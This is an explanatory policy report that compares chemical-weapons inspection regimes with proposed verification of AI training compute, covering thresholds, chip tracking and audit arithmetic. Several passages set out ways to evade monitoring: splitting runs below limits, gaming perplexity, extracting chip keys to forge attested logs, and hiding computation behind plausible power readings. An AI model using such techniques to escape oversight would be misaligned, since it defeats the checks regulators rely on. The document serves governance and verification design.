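Inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs are less demanding. Inspectors check for Schedule 1 chemicals and compare the site's activities with its declaration, but they have less access to records. India's National Authority describes an OCPF inspection as usually a kind of site tour, with inspectors and the government agreeing on any access to records. The British guide describes a fuller check, in which inspectors verify the total quantity the site produced in the previous year. The thoroughness of an inspection may therefore depend partly on the country.

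### Inspection numbers since 2015

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, then partly recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. Sampling declined even before the pandemic, from 11 inspections in 2015 to 6 in 2019. Inspectors took no samples at industrial sites in 2021 or 2022, and in 2024 they again took samples at 6 inspections.

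The OPCW again carried out 200 inspections in 2025, in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at OCPFs. The plan for 2026 was 210 inspections. For 2027 the members have agreed a budget for 241. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed this as a return to the old level.

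It is unclear whether the OPCW will meet these targets. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent inspectors from completing the full 2026 programme. His figures imply that they had completed 45 visits in the first ten weeks of the year, slightly more than if visits were spread evenly over the year. The OPCW saves money by sending a team straight from one site to the next. It did this 54 times in 2024, including 12 times when the second site was in another country.

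### How the OPCW chooses sites

At the 2024 rate, an OCPF has about a 3.1 per cent chance of an inspection in any year (137 ÷ 4,441). If the OPCW drew the sites purely at random, the chance of at least one visit in ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^10 ≈ 0.27

At an average of one visit every 32 years, inspectors would visit about 27 per cent of sites within a decade, and more than a third of sites would still not have had a visit after 32 years.

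The actual draw is weighted. For both Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, India's National Authority lists a fair geographical spread and the characteristics of the site as factors. For OCPFs, it adds proposals from member states. In its algorithms, the OPCW also accounts for whether a site has been inspected before and, if so, when. Many sites fall into more than one category. Since 2014, the OPCW has counted such a site as previously inspected even if the earlier inspection took place under another category's rules. This makes a repeat visit less likely and leaves more inspections for sites that have never been inspected.

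The limit on inspections per country probably matters more. A country need not accept more combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year than three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could receive four inspections, enough to cover a fifth of them. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and beyond that each additional site lowers the chance that any given site is inspected. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit at most 2 per cent a year, or each site once every 50 years on average.

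India seems to have reached this ceiling. *Verification*, published by India's National Authority, lists the country's inspections for each year since 1997. The combined Schedule 3 and OCPF total was exactly 20 in 2014 and 2017 and has never been higher. British plants have been inspected more often than the world average. Britain received 44 OCPF inspections from 2015 to 2024, while the number of declaring organisations fell from 91 to 69. That is an annual rate of about 5.5 per cent, or one inspection per organisation every 18 years, even though the period includes the pandemic.

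The limit spreads the burden fairly among governments, but it makes plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries the least likely to be inspected. This weakness would be worse in an AI agreement with a similar clause, because so much of the world's compute is in the United States and China.

### What a small chance of inspection can deter

The UK National Authority says the inspections are a way to build confidence between states and should also deter violations. How well they deter depends on how many plants a violator uses and for how long. A government that used 20 OCPFs for a weapons programme would face about a 47 per cent chance that inspectors visited at least one of them within a year, assuming each plant had the average chance of inspection. If it used only one plant for one month, the chance of a visit during that month would be about 0.26 per cent, and it would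 have five days' warning of any visit.

These are the chances of an inspection, which can miss a violation. An OCPF inspection lasts a day at most and rarely includes sampling. A careful violator could clean the equipment and show the inspectors an ordinary plant.

The Schedule 2 rules are a stronger deterrent, mainly because inspectors examine records from the three previous years. At the 2024 rate, a site has about an 18 per cent chance of an inspection each year. If selection were random, a factory that falsified its accounts for one year would have about a 46 per cent chance of an inspection covering those accounts within the next three years. The company would have to keep the false figures consistent throughout that time, and its staff, customers and suppliers could all contradict them.

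This matters for AI because training runs are short. If a data centre had the same chance of a visit as an OCPF, inspectors would arrive during a given 100-day run less than 1 per cent of the time. An inspectorate would need either records that survive the run or far more frequent visits. More frequent visits may be affordable, since far fewer than 4,441 sites can host the largest runs. Their number is closer to that of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities, each of which inspectors visit every two or three years.

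Critics have long complained that the OPCW inspects too many low-risk plants. OCPFs received 137 of the 200 inspections in 2024, and many of these plants would be poor places to make a weapon. A plant designed for a single bulk product, such as urea for fertiliser, would need extensive rebuilding before it could make a nerve agent. A small multipurpose plant that changes products every few weeks is a greater concern, but it is also classed as an OCPF.

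The OPCW defends these inspections on the grounds that OCPFs may be capable of making materials for chemical weapons. In 2008 it also changed its selection method to direct inspectors towards the more capable plants. The way it divides inspectors' time partly supports this defence. In 2024 it spent about 3.3 inspector-days for every Schedule 2 site open to inspection, roughly 13 times the 0.26 or so it spent for every OCPF. But this comparison does not show whether the OPCW chooses the right OCPFs to inspect, and in 2024 its members were still discussing how well the selection worked.

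The OPCW can choose only from declared sites, so better selection would not help with undeclared ones. Syria left a production facility and four research facilities out of its original chemical weapons declaration, and added them after the OPCW questioned the gaps. A challenge inspection can reach an undeclared site, but no country had requested such an inspection by autumn 2025.

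## How large must an AI operation be before it has to be declared?

Routine inspections can cover only declared sites, so the size at which an operation must be declared determines whether inspectors can reach it. A low limit requires thousands of harmless businesses to declare, while a high one allows a dangerous operation to stay just below it. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention eased this tradeoff by setting two limits for most chemicals, a lower one for reporting and a higher one for inspection.

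### The chemical limits

| Chemicals handled in a year | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, starred (BZ, an incapacitating agent) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of Part A (other toxic chemicals) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B (precursors such as thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF products containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
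| Other OCPF products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the annex text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a Schedule 2 site is covered if one of its plants exceeded the limit in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to exceed it in the next one. A factory that stops making thiodiglycol can therefore still be inspected for three more years. Production, processing and consumption all count towards the Schedule 2 limits, but only production counts for Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs.

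India's National Authority says in *Thresholds* that inspection limits are generally ten times the declaration limits. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but closer to seven for Schedule 3. Most OCPFs have a single limit for both, so any plant that must be declared is also large enough to be inspected. The exceptions are plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which must be declared from 30 tonnes, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013).

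A firm below the lower limit doesn't have to declare anything, although the ban on chemical weapons still applies to it. A firm between the two limits reports its figures every year but has no routine inspections and needs no facility agreement. At the end of 2024, this middle group contained 254 of the 857 declared Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites (about 30 per cent), but only 176 of the 4,617 OCPFs (less than 4 per cent). The upper limit therefore exempts the largest share of sites from routine inspection where inspections are longest and most intrusive, but barely shortens the long list of OCPFs that can be inspected.

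Reports from the middle group are useful even without inspections. If a firm later grows past the inspection limit, the OPCW already knows about it. Governments must also report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's exports with another's imports.

Mixtures needed their own rule, because otherwise a company that blended a little of a Schedule 2 chemical into a large volume of ink might have to declare a product of no military value. The convention requires a declaration for a weak mixture only if the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical make it a risk. Member states had to agree on the percentages themselves. In 2000 they set a limit of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and Part B of Schedule 2, but they did not agree on Part A until 2009. Mixtures with up to 1 per cent of a Part A chemical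 are exempt, as are those with up to 10 per cent if the annual quantity stays below the inspection limit.

A company may own thousands of AI chips that are spread over many offices and connected by ordinary internet lines, which makes them poorly suited to training a large model. Whether the company has to declare them should depend on how easily it could bring them together, much as the chemical rule depends on how easily a firm could extract the dangerous ingredient.

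### What an AI agreement could count

Most proposals measure an operation's size by the compute used in a training run. Developers have to plan their compute use months ahead, so a state could declare a run before it starts. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger for a pause, because compute is objective and tests cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty draft also uses compute, would rather limit what models can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

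A compute limit needs a rule for counting operations. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer could argue that an 8-bit operation should count as only half a 16-bit one. The treaty draft rules this out by using the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Chips are easier to count than the operations they have performed. The draft sets its cluster limit at 16 Nvidia "H100-equivalents", so a newer, faster chip counts as several. This limit supports the one on compute by making a large run on undeclared chips very slow. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. The CWC also limits equipment to restrict production of the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. A state may run only one small-scale facility to produce them, and no reaction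 vessel there may be larger than 100 litres, which restricts how much the facility could make between inspections.

Electrical power is the easiest quantity to observe from outside, and utilities already record it. EU rules require data centres to report their energy use if their computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 50 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly 73 days. But most data centres of that size store files, process payments or run websites. A power threshold would help a government find sites worth asking about, but inspecting every site above it would waste most of the visits.

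Company size is the weakest measure of danger. Lawmakers use it mainly to spare small firms paperwork, and a revenue limit does that well. But a new company with rich investors can train a very large model before it has any revenue, and a government laboratory may never have any.

Measured capability is closest to what governments worry about, but the measurement comes late, after the developer has built the model. The result also depends on the choice of test and on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities.

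### The limits in force and on paper

| Rule | Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate text, images or video | The developer must document the model |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and manage serious risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on release and report serious incidents |
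| SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | The developer must also publish a safety framework |
| Treaty draft, November 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | The run needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Treaty draft, further training of older models | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Treaty draft, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Treaty draft, clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

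The figures differ so much because the rules have different purposes. SB 53 requires public information only from the few developers at the frontier, so its limit can be high. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, so they set their ban slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They describe their numbers as best guesses. They set a separate limit for older models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights are public, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could limit how much anyone improves them.

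In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users. This flexibility suits a regulator that can demand documents and whose decisions courts can review. Between rival states, a fixed number is safer, because the right to argue about every model would cause constant disputes.

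The EU also comes closest to the CWC's two steps, with light duties at 10^23 FLOP and heavier ones at 10^25. The treaty draft has no tier for reporting alone. Every run above its lower limit requires on-site inspectors, and any cluster that must be declared must also be monitored. A reporting tier would let inspectors concentrate on the larger runs, but it would leave a gap in a treaty premised on the view that a single violation could be catastrophic.

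### How a compute limit decays

The amount of mustard gas that a tonne of thiodiglycol can yield is the same as it was in 1997, because chemistry fixes it. The amount of compute that a given level of AI capability requires keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and better data. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the compute needed to match today's models after *t* years is:

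compute needed = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

The table applies this formula to a model at SB 53's limit and to one at the treaty draft's ban threshold. The last column shows how long the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would take to train the smaller model, again at 40 per cent of top speed.

| Years from now | FLOP to match a 10^26 model | FLOP to match a 10^24 model | Time on 16 H100s for the 10^24 model |
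|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 51 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8.5 days |

After three years, a run that the draft would ban today could fit under the limit for monitoring and finish in less than nine days on undeclared chips. This result depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and in about 25 months if it improves threefold. The estimate also comes from a period when companies spent freely on large experiments, and a ban on large runs would probably slow the discovery of better methods. Even so, a limit written into a treaty and left unchanged for a decade would be useless at either rate.

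A fixed limit also burdens the wrong firms over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a 10^25 FLOP run, and many of them will produce models well behind the frontier. The authorities then receive more declarations about ordinary models while some of the most capable ones fall below the limit.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that improvements in efficiency would not erode. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score follows from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

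loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half every time has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better. Researchers normally measure both after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" as the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The milestone for crossing them might be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

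Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with each increase requiring proof of adequate safeguards first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, because Altman and Brockman do tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. But a government could not base a declaration on that condition until someone supplied a number.

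The main attraction of perplexity is that it measures a result, so a developer that reaches a loss of 0.70 gets the same score even if it used a sixth of the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks it is much better than compute alone because it measures a result.

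Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of his own company's models and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time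 to find better training methods.

A developer could also game the measure, since a limit would give it a reason to make its models look worse than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". The model would score worse because it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" appeared, but it would lose little of practical value. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

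Comparing companies is also difficult, as Pachocki acknowledged. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two equally good models might each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second seems to have crossed a limit that the first has only approached. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text.

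A count of all training operations includes reinforcement learning, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining but misses gains made elsewhere, including from reinforcement learning. Compute is more practical for declarations because a government can ask for the figure before the training run. Perplexity would be more useful as evidence that a compute limit needs to change.

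### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute limits

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This figure matters more for treaties than the other one Anthropic released, and outsiders had tended to assume it was higher.

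Judged by compute alone, those models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one larger model, but it has to publish a release report only for models that meet the definition. California passed the law in 2025, and by its second year the limit already excluded some leading models.

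backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor could soon train dangerous models. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

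How damaging the disclosure is depends on where an agreement sets its limit for clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, while a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 500 years. The disclosure is therefore a strong argument against watching only the largest data centres, but a much weaker one against the treaty draft, at least until efficiency has improved for a few more years.

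### Splitting work to stay below a limit

Any numerical limit gives people a reason to divide their work into smaller parts. Some of the CWC's limits allow this. Its Schedule 2 limits apply to each plant, so on a plain reading two plants on one site could each make 900 kg of a Part B chemical without a declaration. For Schedule 3, the inspection limit applies to the whole site's combined production, which removes the incentive to split production between buildings.

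An AI developer could divide its work by time, site or company to stay below a declaration threshold. To address division over time, the rules can count all the compute that went into a model, whenever it was used. SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, including when a large model generates data to train a smaller one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Several companies could still modify a model in turn, each using less than that share, unless the running total of compute carries over with the model.

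Owners could avoid declaring an operation by splitting its chips among sites, so the rules must define a cluster. In the treaty draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. The draft also caps a cluster's memory, to prevent illicit training across many small clusters, and forbids owners to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. The limit is meant to be high enough that ordinary people don't break the rules by accident, but low enough that combining many small clusters is impractical.

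For companies, the usual remedy is to count everything under common control, as SB 53 does when it adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. This fails if the partners are legally independent or hide their connection. A cloud company sees only the part of a run on its own machines, so developers and data-centre operators would both have to file declarations. An inspectorate could then look for mismatches between the two sets, as the OPCW does with declared imports and exports.

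Splitting an operation to evade the rules is harder when there is one limit for reporting and a higher one for inspection than when there is a single limit. Under the Schedule 2 rules, a firm can avoid inspection by keeping each plant just below the higher limit, but it still has to report them all, and several plants at 95 per cent of that limit would attract attention. To avoid reporting as well, the firm would need more than ten times as many plants.

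### Changing the limit in time

The CWC has a simplified procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member state objects within another 90 days, it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. The process can take up to 14 months. If any member state objects, the question goes to the annual conference of all members.

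The member states first amended the lists in 2019, 22 years after the convention came into force, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. They were responding to the use of a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first proposal in October 2018, and the changes took effect in June 2020. Twenty months was fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members, but in that time a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would make an AI limit about 20 times too high.

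Some AI rules allow faster changes. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. SB 53 is slower to change because the legislature has to pass any updates to the definitions, which a state department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

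Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and since the Council would at first consist of the United States and China, either could block it. A web version of the same draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the decision to a council of 15 states, which would vote by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Majority voting would stop a single country from blocking a change, but the United States and China probably wouldn't let other countries set limits for their companies.

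A treaty could avoid most of these votes by lowering the limit automatically. A cut of 36 per cent every quarter would match a sixfold annual gain, and members would have to vote only to stop or change it. They would need evidence that the rate was still right, which Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest getting from a broad set of capability tests. If a level of performance that took 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began now takes 2 × 10^24, the limit should fall to a fifth of its original value. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

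Lowering the limit works only until it reaches equipment that many people own. After three years at the sixfold rate, the threshold for the treaty draft's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about four and a half months. No inspectorate could keep track of every such chip. Scher and colleagues propose also restricting research into better training methods, to slow the decay. Inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

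## What could inspectors check at a data centre or an AI developer?

At a declared chemical plant, an inspector counts stocks and equipment, reads the records and occasionally takes a sample. Each of these tasks has a rough counterpart for AI.

| At a chemical plant | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Count stocks and equipment | Count chips and compare serial numbers with the makers' sales records | The count shows what the chips could do, not what they did |
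| Analyse a sample | Rerun a randomly chosen piece of the declared computation and compare the results | The inspector also needs the company's code and data |
| Read production logs and invoices | Read job logs, cloud bills and saved copies of the model | The operator's own computers write most of these records |
| Draw up a mass balance | Compare the hours the chips were available with the hours the declared work needed | The answer depends on how efficiently the chips worked |
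| Look for unusual filters or antidotes | Look for unexplained power lines, cooling and fast network cables | Harmless and dangerous AI work use the same equipment |

AI inspectors lack some of the evidence that chemical inspectors rely on. Removing two tonnes of thiodiglycol leaves a two-tonne shortfall in the mass balance, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent even in a mislabelled drum, whereas inspectors can't tell what a model can do from its weights file without running it. A reaction vessel may also hold traces of earlier products. A chip's memory keeps no trace of earlier work once the operator has overwritten it, so AI inspectors depend on records made at the time of the computation.

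Counting chips is the check closest to existing practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report where their AI chips are. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone moved chips out. If 1 per cent of 10,000 listed chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

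Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. The millions of chips sold before any registry existed would be harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control chips, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

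### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the inspectors' task to four questions. Did the company carry out the computation it declared? Did that computation follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips? A violator has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

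They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it observes | Who must cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models a chip has run | Chip designer, data-centre operator, developer | Early versions on sale, but probably too weak against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Operator and developer; network equipment makers for the strongest versions | Small pilots |
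| Physical sensors, with reruns of sample work | Power draw and other signals; whether declared results can be reproduced | Operator for the sensors, developer for code and data | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | The government and employer, who must let staff talk, and the staff themselves | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's answers and the declaration | Government, employer and staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
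| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Nobody in the inspected country | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first layer relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about what it is or what it has run. The chip starts only with approved system software, which logs the code and data used in each job and must stop the operator from deleting incriminating logs. The chip signs the log with a secret key stored inside it, and an inspector can verify the signature. This layer could be the most exact of the six, because the others rely on evidence from outside the chip.

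But anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false logs. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair such a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari, drawing on earlier studies, says that the H100's protected mode did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that it would add this.

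Network taps are separate devices, so owners could install them without replacing their chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data passing through the cable. An inspector can later pick a fingerprint and demand the original data. If the company hands over different data, the fingerprint won't match.

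*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya et al., 2026) combines taps with reruns of the declared work. The inspecting and inspected sides would each supply computers they trust and compare the results. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of this kind on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Its partner Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures and successes. These trials are useful, but a single rack is far smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge that the fingerprinting method doesn't address undeclared sites or whether the declared work was allowed.

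The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so a secret training run at such a company would have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit does not identify anyone as an informant. A government could still pick a small, loyal team and isolate it, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

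### Physical access as a substitute for new technology

Scher and Thiergart's main conclusion is that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. For example, an inspector with a camera and a list of serial numbers can already do much the same job as proposed technology for checking remotely roughly where chips are. With that technology, servers in known places would time a chip's answers to signed messages. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a version secure against a hostile state was at least two years away. In April 2026, Ansari still classed tamper-resistant versions as needing research, though he considered simpler software versions feasible in the near term.

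Inspectors could also use their access to help prevent training, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and network equipment. However, this method is becoming less effective because developers have learned to train with less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

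Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Governments can already use physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring and export controls. On-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches are among the methods Ansari considers most useful for a multilateral treaty, but all three need more research. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so secret work by chipmakers or governments may be further along.

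On-chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough, which makes at least five and a half years in total. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year over that period, developers could match today's models with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute, and the meters would have to detect very small training runs. An agreement that waited for them could therefore come too late to control the models that worry governments now. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds, however, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, provided they install purpose-built equipment and set up a data centre that both sides have checked.

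### An audit of one training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days. It says that the chips achieved 40 per cent of their top speed, a share known as utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and 60 days contain 5.18 million seconds, so the declared total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million × 0.4 ≈ 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector can reach the same figure by another route. Training a standard model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. If the model has 300 billion weights and the developer trained it on 11.5 trillion tokens:

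6 × 300 billion × 11.5 trillion ≈ 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The two totals agree, so the declaration is at least consistent. Inspectors would then compare it with evidence from the site and the developer.

| Evidence | Would support the declaration | Would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | 10,000 chips with serial numbers that match the makers' records | Another 2,000 chips on the same network |
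| Cloud bills and job logs | 14.4 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) | 18 million chip-hours, or unexplained jobs on the same chips |
| Saved model and training data | 300 billion weights and 11.5 trillion tokens | A model half that size |
| Electricity meters | Somewhat less than 18 gigawatt-hours for the servers | 5 gigawatt-hours, too little for the declared work |
| Reruns of sample work | The same results, apart from small hardware differences | Different results, or missing data |

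The electricity figure assumes 1,250 eight-chip servers that each draw up to 10 kilowatts, and it leaves out cooling.

All of this evidence could support the declaration and still leave room for a hidden run, because the inspectors don't know how efficiently the chips could have done the work. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve about 50 per cent utilisation. They propose calculating how many chip-hours the declared work would have needed at a realistic best rate:

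chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed per hour × best utilisation)

2.07 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 11.5 million

The cluster had 14.4 million chip-hours available, so 2.9 million are unexplained. At 50 per cent utilisation, the developer could have finished the declared run in 48 days and used the other 12 for something else. In those 12 days the cluster could perform another 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans a run.

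The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips, restarts or inefficient code. Fault logs would show the first two, and inspectors could test the third by timing part of the code on similar chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency, which would save them money and leave less time unexplained.

Power readings narrow the gap less than one might expect. The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying, their format, and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can influence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much computation an operator could hide behind an honest-looking electricity reading. Roughly:

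hidden share of capacity = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation + slack from idle power and other overheads

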